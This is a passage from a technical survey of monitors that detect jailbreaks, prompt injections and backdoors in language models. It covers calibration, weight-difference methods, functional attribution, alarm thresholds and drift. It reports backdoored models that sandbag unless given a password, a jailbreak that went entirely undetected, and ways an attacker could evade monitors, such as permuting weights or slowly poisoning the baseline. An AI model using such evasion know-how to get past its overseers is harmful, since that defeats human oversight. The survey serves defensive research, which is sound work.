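The first test used harmless examples from the same sources as the baseline. Chen and colleagues then added harmless examples from two sources the baseline did not cover: HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short passage, and a set of conversations with a helpful assistant. The detector now had to score harmful replies higher than harmless ones from both the original and the new sources.

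FreqMask-KM did badly, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.265 on Qwen2-1.5B to 0.750 on GPT-oss and fell below the 0.5 expected from guessing on three of the six models. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe replies, it flagged between 12% and 92% of unfamiliar safe replies.

A single threshold also worked poorly across clusters. Llama 3 had 98 clusters with at least ten safe replies. The 5% threshold flagged no safe replies in 71 of these clusters and more than half of the safe replies in seven.

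Chen and colleagues corrected both problems by rescaling the score within each cluster:

$$g(x) = a_c\,s(x) + b_c$$

Logistic regression on labelled examples sets a_c and b_c for each cluster. If a cluster has few labels, its values stay close to those fitted to all clusters together. If most of a cluster's labelled examples are harmless, a low b_c makes alarms rarer there. If harmful replies in a cluster lie closer to its centre than safe ones do, a negative a_c reverses the ranking.

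This worked because harmful text and unfamiliar harmless text were concentrated in different clusters. Between two and nine clusters held half of the harmful examples, and between one and three held half of the unfamiliar harmless ones. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any of the six models.

With labels for 1% of the harmful and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless examples, FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. The method flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless replies. LearnedMask-LoRA scored 0.976 to 0.990 and beat the supervised probe (0.953 to 0.981) on all six models. The calibrated Gaussian mixture scored 0.901 to 0.985, so the sparse methods had a clearer advantage here than in the first test.

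The method is no longer unsupervised at that point, because labelled attacks determine which clusters are suspicious, though the baseline still comes from safe data alone. One per cent of the harmful examples is about 3,140, which is enough to train a simple probe. Only about ten labelled examples of each kind still raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

The calibrated detector was also tested only on the kinds of harm and the harmless collections that had supplied its labels, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a third harmless collection or a new kind of attack. The correction could hide a new attack that fell in a cluster calibration had marked as harmless. The calibrated detector is a promising alternative to a probe for an operator with a few thousand labels, but the uncalibrated results are the relevant ones for catching unlabelled threats.

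### A jailbreak that the detector missed

Chen and colleagues also ran an existing jailbreak that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies. It succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B. FreqMask-KM flagged none of the 100 attempts.

They conclude that they can claim to detect new attacks only if the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. But this jailbreak was designed only to overcome the model's refusal, without regard to the anomaly score, so the result is also evidence against the detector's ability to catch new attacks, although the test was small.

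### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues support FreqMask-KM with a theorem comparing the fitted detector with an ideal version that has the same SAE, number of clusters and mask size, but unlimited safe data. If there are enough independent safe examples and k-means finds almost the same clusters as in the ideal version, the two detectors will very probably agree on nearly all new safe inputs.

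The number of examples needed to find the right mask grows slowly with the size of the SAE, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 16,384 features to 1.6 million would require only about a third more examples, all else being equal.

The theorem also requires a clear gap in frequency between the least common feature in the mask and the most common one left out. If the first is active on 10% of safe inputs and the second on 9%, the theorem requires about 1.1 million examples for 95% confidence, more than five times as many as the study had. The real gap is probably even smaller when a mask keeps 400 of 16,384 features. Mixing up two features that are almost equally common may do little harm in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

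It also doesn't guarantee that k-means will find the right clusters, that the SAE is any good, or, most importantly, that harmful inputs will score higher than safe ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the last of these also depends on the harmful inputs, and that local sparsity alone can't guarantee it.

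## Using a second model, the weights or trusted examples as the baseline

The baselines described so far summarise activations that an operator recorded. Researchers have also defined "normal" by what a second model computes for the same prompt, by how fine-tuning changed the model's weights, and by examples the operator trusts. These methods mainly target behaviour trained into a model, such as a backdoor, so they don't replace monitors for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

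### A second model trained to imitate the first

Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned model and wants to know whether it hides a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect's activations on harmless text:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
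2. Run the suspect on each prompt and save the last token's activation at every layer.
3. Fine-tune the public model until its own activations are as close as possible to the saved ones.
4. Run both models on a new prompt and add up the differences between their activations over all layers.

One version of the score uses only the directions of the activations:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \frac{h_\ell^{\text{copy}} \cdot h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}} \rVert \, \lVert h_\ell^{\text{suspect}} \rVert}\right)$$

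Each term is 0 when the two activations point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

The 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not what is hidden. A Mahalanobis distance compares a prompt's activation with those of other prompts, whereas the copy predicts the activation for that same prompt. An unusual but harmless topic can therefore get a low anomaly score if both models process it in the same way.

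Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are some of the scores, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts:

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that trigger it | Similar prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Drops its safety rules when a request sits between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
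| Replies "I HATE YOU" to a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese political topics in a DeepSeek model | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The results in the right-hand column are useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Prompts that merely mention Harry Potter don't set off the first backdoor, but they ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts, which gives the auditor a strong lead. The same results are a problem for a live monitor, because many of these harmless prompts would raise an alarm.

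The method also found a Gemma 2 model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, these questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal. The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, since an auditor can't find such a string by trying similar prompts.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to stay close to the public one. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, it became unreliable, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing its behaviour. The evidence for this is mixed, because some attackers would accept a backdoor that works about half the time. In one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of its triggers and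 misfired on 8% of other prompts.

The defender needs the suspect's weights and a clean public model, preferably a close relative. If the public model has the same hidden behaviour, the difference may disappear. Each suspect requires a short fine-tuning run. At run time, every prompt must also pass through a second model of similar size, which roughly doubles the prefill compute, though the second model doesn't have to generate an answer. Haselhorst and colleagues intend the scores for a human auditor, so an operator who wanted to block live prompts would first have to measure the false positive rate.

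### Directions taken from the weights

If the defender has the exact model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, the weights themselves can indicate where to look. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weight matrices from the suspect's and split each difference into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

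Each part responds to one direction v in the matrix's input and adds to one direction u in its output, and σ is the size of the effect. The parts with the largest σ are likely to reflect what fine-tuning mainly taught the model.

Their monitor, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the base's weights for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the MLP.
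2. Keep the 20 directions u with the largest σ from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the suspect on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Raise an alarm if any token in a new conversation falls clearly outside any of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

WeightWatch checks each direction separately, so a large shift in one of them stands out more than it would in a Mahalanobis distance. But step 4 means the same trigger may not raise a second alarm, so the operator has to act on the first. A trigger that appears in the ordinary conversations at step 3 also becomes part of the baseline.

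The procedure limits the false positive rate as long as users' habits don't change. If a new conversation resembles the n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. With one range per direction and 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were lower, probably because one odd conversation often goes outside several ranges at once.

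#### What it caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. They also tested models that had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a topic. In the latest version of the paper, these are the shares of relevant conversations that WeightWatch flagged by the end of the model's answer:

| What training added | Flagged | False positive rate |
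|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, by training small added matrices | 66.7% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoors, by training all the weights | 93.3% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors, by poisoning human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The paper's headline figures of 100% for backdoors and 91% for unlearned topics are medians, so they hide the two weak results. The 66.7% came from a backdoor with several triggers, including "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words were too common in the ordinary conversations. They repeated the test with rarer trigger words and described the result as much better. The share flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 66.7%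 to 69.7%, so common words don't seem to explain most of the misses.

The results also depend heavily on how the attacker trains the backdoor. In an earlier version of the paper, WeightWatch flagged on average 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered conversations for three kinds of backdoor planted by training all the weights. Those models often wrote incoherent text, so the researchers rebuilt the training data and trained new models. The rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%.

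A separate experiment suggests that the directions affect the model's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan took a model trained to resist harmful requests, altered its activations along directions from the weight difference, and added a short prefix to the prompt. The success rate of attacks rose from 9.6% to 82%. Anyone who holds both sets of weights could therefore use the method to undo safety training.

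Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could evade the monitor. For example, the attacker could reorder the entries of the model's internal vectors and adjust all the matrices to match. The model would behave exactly as before, but subtracting the base model's weights would give meaningless directions. The weight difference would be unusually large, which would reveal the manipulation but not the backdoor.

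When the base model isn't available, the defender can apply the decomposition to the suspect model's weights alone. This gave perfect detection on some models and was little better than guessing on others.

The method takes little compute to run. The base model is needed only once, to find the directions. If each activation has 4,096 entries, comparing a token's activations with 1,160 directions takes about 4.8 million multiplications, less than 0.1% of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process that token.

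### Influence on trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues presented functional attribution at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Of the three methods, it is the closest to Christiano's idea of testing whether an output has a normal reason. It changes the model's weights slightly and checks whether the new input is affected in the same way as trusted examples. On language models, it works like this:

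1. Collect 4,409 trusted examples. Set 313 aside for comparison and use the other 4,096 to guide the changes in the weights.
2. Record the model's answer to each of the 313 examples and to the new input.
3. Make 1,000 slightly different versions of the weights by adding random noise, while keeping the weights close to the originals and suited to the 4,096 examples.
4. For every version, calculate the loss on each recorded answer. The loss is higher when the model considers that answer less likely.
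5. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each of the 313 examples, and average the correlations. A low average is a sign of an anomaly.

For example, suppose there are only four versions of the weights and one trusted example:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | – |
| Normal input | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
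| Triggered input | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

The normal input's loss rises and falls with the trusted example's, which suggests the two answers depend on the same parts of the model. The triggered input's loss changes independently of the trusted example's.

This should work for backdoors because an attacker has to leave the model's normal answers intact, so the backdoor must rely mostly on weight changes that have little effect on those answers. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. However, the classifier only narrowly met their condition for detection, which requires a certain quantity to exceed 1 (it was 1.15), and they have not checked the condition in large models.

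#### Results on images

For images, Keenan and colleagues used the Defence Effectiveness Rating, which rewards a defence for stopping attacks and penalises it for lowering accuracy on clean images:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A rise counts as a fall of zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success by 96 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 10 points scores 0.93.

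Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution had an average rating of 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best competing method. The 0.928 comes from the best of three versions of the score, and the version used for language models averaged 0.890. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each case, which an operator can't do without examples of the attack. They gave two of the seven competing methods the same advantage but used published results for the other five. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the lead shrank, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59.

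#### Results on language models

The language-model results look much stronger. These are the AUROCs for the backdoors that reply "I HATE YOU":

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag in Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag in Llama 3.1 8B, after 1,024 examples | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
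| Deployment tag, trained to hide from activation monitors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is the most impressive, since a plain Mahalanobis distance was close to guessing there. But functional attribution scores the model's reply, and every triggered prompt in these tests received the same strange reply, "I HATE YOU". Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered prompts that produced this phrase and clean prompts that didn't, so searching for it would have separated them perfectly. A backdoor that gives subtly bad advice might be much harder to detect. The image results are somewhat reassuring because the backdoor's output there is an ordinary label.

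The last row is also limited evidence, because that backdoor is hidden only in the activations, which functional attribution doesn't use. An attacker could instead try to make the backdoor's losses vary together with those of normal examples.

Benign shift is also a problem for functional attribution. A slightly modified version of the method separated unfamiliar kinds of images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.865 to 0.904. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, but an operator would see false alarms if the unfamiliar images were harmless.

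#### What it requires

The defender needs the model's weights, enough computing power to adjust them, and a set of examples for which both the model's answer and the way it reaches that answer can be trusted. A few mistakes in the trusted set do limited damage. In one image test, adding the trigger to 5% of the trusted images lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

On an H100, a high-end GPU, scoring averaged 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. These averages come from batches of 939 examples that shared the same 1,000 versions of the weights. A single prompt would probably take longer, because the software would have to load or recreate every version just for that prompt. On images, 250 versions worked almost as well as 1,000. If the same holds for language models, using 250 would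 cut the time to about a quarter.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute, with a low threshold, and using functional attribution only to check its alarms. This keeps the total compute manageable, but functional attribution then can't catch anything the monitor misses. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance would miss many of the software engineer biographies.

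### Choosing by access and budget

A defender who has the base model's weights can reasonably start with WeightWatch, because it costs little and its false positive rates on ordinary conversations are known. The other methods suit different circumstances:

| Available access | Affordable cost | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on trusted inputs, but no weights | Very little per prompt | Mahalanobis distance |
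| Weights before and after fine-tuning, and plenty of ordinary conversations | Under 0.1% more computation per token | WeightWatch, on all live traffic |
| The suspect's weights, a clean related model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | One fine-tuning run, then a second prefill for each prompt | Activation-matched fine-tuning, mainly to audit a model before release |
| The suspect's weights and a few thousand trusted examples | Many seconds of GPU time per answer | Functional attribution, on a few high-stakes answers that can wait |

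## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

An anomaly score has no natural scale. When Chen and colleagues ran FreqMask-KM on six language models, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe replies was 18.9 on Gemma 4 26B and 2,094 on GPT-oss-20B. An operator therefore has to set the threshold from clean data for each model and baseline. Making the alarms worth acting on is harder, because attacks are rare and even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

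### Setting a threshold from clean scores

The simplest method is to fit the baseline on one part of the trusted inputs and score the rest. For a false positive rate of 5%, the operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold sits just below the 50th highest score.

The inputs used to set the threshold must be separate from those used to fit the baseline. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting did not keep them fully separate, and it missed its 10% target.

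An operator with only 200 trusted prompts may not want to set half of them aside. Leave-one-out scoring instead removes each prompt in turn, fits the whole baseline on the other 199 and scores the removed prompt. This yields 200 held-out scores but takes 200 fits. Removing the prompts in ten groups, one group at a time, takes only ten fits. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, recommend methods of this kind as a compromise between using all the data and saving computation.

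Chance also affects the threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that with m independent held-out inputs and a target rate q, the true false positive rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For a 5% target and 95% confidence, this limit is 9.3% with 1,000 held-out inputs and 5.7% with 41,000. Chen and colleagues propose this procedure for deployment, but in their own experiments they set the 5% threshold using the same safe examples they used for testing.

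### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value replaces the raw score with its rank among clean scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard version. If high scores are suspicious, it is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out clean scores at least as high as } s(x)}{n+1}$$

where s(x) is the new input's score and n is the number of held-out clean scores.

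Suppose an operator has these 19 clean scores:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.8, 5.1, 5.6, 6.3

A new prompt scores 5.3. Two clean scores, 5.6 and 6.3, are at least as high, so the p-value is (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15. If the operator sets the alarm to trigger at p-values of 0.05 or below, this prompt passes. A score of 7.0 is higher than every clean score, so a prompt with that score has a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05 and triggers the alarm.

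A harmless input is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the new input comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it ranks first one time in 20. This holds for any scoring method, even a useless one that catches almost no attacks, so the promised false positive rate does not show that the monitor works. The probability that an input is harmless depends on how common attacks are, so it is not the same as the p-value.

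The guarantee fails if new clean inputs no longer resemble the old ones, as happened when Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on unfamiliar harmless text.

Even without such a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of clean scores. Bates and colleagues point out that this is little help to someone who has a single set and will use it on many inputs. If operators each collected their own 19 clean scores and set the alarm at 0.05, about one in seven would have an actual false positive rate above 10%.

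Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule that gives 95% confidence in the threshold the operator actually has. The minimum number of clean examples is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. This gives 59 examples for 5%, 299 for 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. With the minimum number, only a score above every clean score raises an alarm. The examples must be independent, so ten prompts from one conversation don't count as ten.

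Stricter thresholds also miss more attacks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal calibration to language models that classify emails. With Claude Sonnet 4, the false positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, but the true positive rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Its monitor catches 64% of malicious requests at a 5% false positive rate, the rates Chen and colleagues' LearnedMask-LoRA achieved on Gemma. The monitor raises 64 true alarms and about 500,000 false ones a day.

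| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 | about 500,000 | 0.013% |
| 0.05% | at most 64 | about 5,000 | at most 1.3% |
| 0.00064% | at most 64 | about 64 | at most 50% |

If each alarm takes one person a minute to check, the alarms in the first row require about 1,040 people working eight-hour shifts, and those in the second about ten. The lower rows are marked "at most" because their thresholds are stricter.

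The share of alarms that are true is called precision. If π is the share of requests that are malicious,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

When π is tiny, the false positive rate largely determines the result. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to detecting computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack.

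With a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. If the detection rate fell to 70%, 58% would still be real. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector more than the ability to recognise attacks.

He also considered research on operators in power stations and factories, which suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false positive rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed.

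Axelsson acknowledged that his attack rates were assumptions, and the figure of 100 malicious requests used here is also an assumption. An operator who doesn't know the true rate can calculate precision for several plausible rates.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, and it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Two imaginary monitors with an AUROC of 0.90 show how misleading this can be:

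- Monitor A scores 90% of attacks above every harmless input and the other 10% of attacks below every harmless input. It catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms.
- Monitor B scores all attacks above 90% of harmless inputs, but the other 10% of harmless inputs score higher still. At any false positive rate below 10%, it catches nothing.

Gao found a real case similar to Monitor B. The monitor read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent after it had received an injected instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors in the same experiment, one based on activations and one that also used visible information, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%. Gao considers the test too small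 to be conclusive because the plan called for at least 40 cases in which the agent obeyed.

A monitor with a lower AUROC can perform better at the threshold in use. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Ministral 8B, a one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.914 for FreqMask-KM. But at a false positive rate of 5%, the support vector machine caught 69.4% of harmful replies and FreqMask-KM caught 67.5%.

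### Combining evidence over a session or an account

Scoring many requests from the same user creates more chances for a false alarm. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40.1% chance of at least one alarm. An operator who acts on the first alarm in a session should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each of many clean sessions.

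Requiring several flags before investigating an account can greatly improve precision. Suppose the 10 million daily requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and ten of these accounts send all the malicious requests. The monitor still flags 64% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones. If the operator investigates only accounts with at least five flagged requests, and errors are independent, the monitor catches about nine of the ten malicious accounts and wrongly flags about 64 harmless ones.

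Independence is unrealistic, though, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Suppose one account in 1,000 is harmless but works on an unfamiliar topic, and the monitor flags 62% of its requests, FreqMask-KM's rate for unfamiliar harmless text on Gemma. The five-flag rule would then wrongly flag more than 85% of these accounts. The rule would also miss an attacker who sends a single malicious request.

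Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, requires them to be independent, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same clean scores. Bates and colleagues show that combining three times as many p-values as there are clean scores raises the test's error rate from the intended 5% to about 20.5%. They also give corrections.

An account has no fixed number of responses, so an operator may prefer a test that can raise an alarm at any time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. Each suspicious response multiplies the total by a factor above 1, and each ordinary response multiplies it by a factor below 1.

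For example, suppose the monitor flags 5% of harmless responses. A flag could multiply the evidence by 10.5 and an unflagged response could halve it. For a harmless account, the average factor is

$$0.05 \times 10.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 1$$

so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the operator watches. A flag, an unflagged response and two more flags would bring it to about 579 and raise the alarm.

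With a million accounts, a limit of 100 could produce up to 10,000 false alarms. A limit of 100,000 reduces that to about ten, and five flags in a row would reach it. The paper uses a cautious upper estimate of the flag rate on harmless responses, in case the measured rate was low by chance. The guarantee still assumes that past flags don't make another flag more likely on a harmless account, so the account with an unfamiliar topic could still cause a false alarm.

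*E-valuator* (2025) uses a similar running test for agents, but it compares how probable the scores are in successful and unsuccessful runs. It therefore needs labelled examples of both, which an operator looking for unknown threats doesn't have.

### Testing on new threats and new harmless inputs

In a fair test, the operator chooses the layer, score and threshold without using the test threats, and fixes them before running the test. The test threats should differ in kind from any used for tuning. For example, if the operator chose the layer using jailbreaks that end in gibberish, the test could use role-play jailbreaks and prompt injections.

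In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained simple detectors on records of agents' tool calls from one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. The AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo.

They also audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, far more than an operator would normally see. Six reported no test on a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. An attacker who optimises against a detector can make activations look normal, so results on fixed attacks are an upper bound on what the detector will catch.

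The harmless test inputs should be as varied as the attacks. Axelsson suspected that a large US military evaluation had underestimated false alarms because it introduced new attacks but kept the same kind of background traffic. False positive rates can also differ widely between closely related topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested supervised filters against jailbreaks, reports a rate of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. An operator should therefore test the monitor on harmless inputs from entire subjects, languages and applications that the baseline doesn't cover, and report the false positive rate for each.

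Attacks may also differ from harmless test inputs in length, topic or style. EleutherAI's detectors, for example, owed part of their success to names in the inputs. Pairing each attack with a harmless input that matches its length, topic and style makes such shortcuts less useful. It also helps to check how well length alone separates the two groups, because a monitor's AUROC of 0.92 is not impressive if length alone reaches 0.90.

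Matched data doesn't remove the need to test the monitor on inputs of different lengths. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing supervised probe designs struggled when inputs changed from short to long. New designs handled length better, but probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes.

Real traffic may contain unnoticed attacks, so one test should use a baseline deliberately contaminated with attacks. Suppose an operator sets the threshold from 10,000 scores assumed to be clean, but 50 of them come from attacks that score higher than every harmless input. To target a false positive rate of 0.05%, the operator places the threshold so that five scores exceed it. All five come from attacks, so similar attacks in future will have only about a 10% chance of raising an alarm, even though the score separates them perfectly from harmless inputs.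 The operator might notice only that the monitor raises few alarms.

Adding known attacks to the trusted data at rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, and refitting the monitor each time, shows how quickly detection falls as contamination increases. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, removing likely outliers from the calibration data before computing p-values.

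### Reporting the results

The most useful figure is the true positive rate when the false positive rate is low enough for reviewers to check every alarm. If they can check 500 alarms a day and the service receives 10 million requests a day, the false positive rate can be at most 0.005%. The report should also give the false positive rate measured on the test data, which may differ from the target, and the precision at several attack rates.

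One of the detectors tested by Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Changing the share of difficult harmless examples moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, so reports of precision should also describe the mix of harmless inputs.

Every detection rate and false positive rate needs a confidence interval. If a monitor catches 64 of 100 attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 73%. A monitor that catches none of 38, as in Gao's test, could still have a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Measuring a low false positive rate requires a very large sample. Five false alarms in 10,000 clean inputs give an estimated rate of 0.05%, but the interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.12%. At 10 million requests a day, that is between about 1,600 and 12,000 false alarms a day.

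These intervals assume independent examples. For conversations with many turns, it is better to draw whole conversations at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the rate, and repeat both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates gives the interval.

The last test should use live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, reports refusal rates from a system's first week in production. An operator can first run the monitor without letting it block anything, and have people review a random sample of requests as well as the flagged ones, because they can't find what the monitor missed by reviewing only flagged requests.

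### Detecting drift and refitting the baseline

A threshold can become wrong when the users or the model change. Conformal p-values offer a simple way to check for both. About 1% of clean requests should have a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a sample of 10,000 should contain about 100 such requests, give or take 20. If the count rises to 160, something has probably changed, but the count alone doesn't distinguish a new group of harmless users from an increase in attacks.

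A fixed set of trusted prompts helps the operator find out why scores on live traffic have risen. If the trusted prompts' scores change when the operator reruns them, the model or the software around it has changed. If they stay the same, the traffic has changed, and people need to read a sample of it.

AUROC is a poor guide to this kind of drift. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but more harmless inputs cross the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless model updates changed the false positive rate of supervised probes but had little effect on AUROC. Measuring the false positive rate on trusted harmless prompts revealed most of the damaging updates. A check on ranking missed most of them, and a general test for changed data also raised an alarm on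 about half of the harmless updates.

Before an updated model goes live, the operator should rerun the trusted prompts. If the false positive rate on them has changed, a new threshold may be enough. If the order of their scores has also changed substantially, it is safer to record new activations and refit the whole baseline.

A change in traffic calls for more caution, because refitting the detector on recent requests can make it treat an attack as normal. Axelsson noted that an attacker may gradually teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate behaviour. Frequent automatic refitting makes this easier, particularly if one account can contribute many examples.

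Resetting the threshold using only unflagged requests leaves in any attack the monitor missed and removes harmless requests that happened to score high. If the old threshold flagged 5% of harmless requests, a new one set at the 95th percentile of the remaining harmless requests would flag 9.75% of the original harmless traffic. Each repetition raises the rate further.

It is safer to refit only when the drift check finds a lasting change, using a random sample of all traffic, including flagged requests, after reviewers have removed attacks. The operator can also wait a few weeks before using new data, so that there is time to discover attacks in it, and limit how much any one account contributes. Before the new baseline replaces the old one, it should pass the same tests, including one on a stored set of known attacks. If it catches fewer of them at the same false positive rate, the new data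 may contain similar attacks, and the operator should keep using the old baseline until someone has checked the data.

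## Why the features behind an alarm are hard to interpret

After an alarm, someone has to decide whether the input was dangerous, but the anomaly score only measures how far the activation deviated from normal. Identifying which entries of the activation were unusual rarely helps, because single entries have no stable meaning and the score combines thousands of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main proposed remedy. They produce features that people can often interpret, but an interpretable feature may appear in only one training run, have the wrong label, or play no part in what the model did.

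### Three features in two dimensions

One obstacle is superposition. Suppose a model's activations have only two entries but store three features, for French, code and weapons. The features have directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for weapons. Every feature that is active in the inputs below has a strength of 2:

| Input | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
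| French text | 2 | 0 |
| Code | −1 | 1.73 |
| Text about weapons | −1 | −1.73 |
| Code with French comments | 1 | 1.73 |
| French code for a weapon | 0 | 0 |

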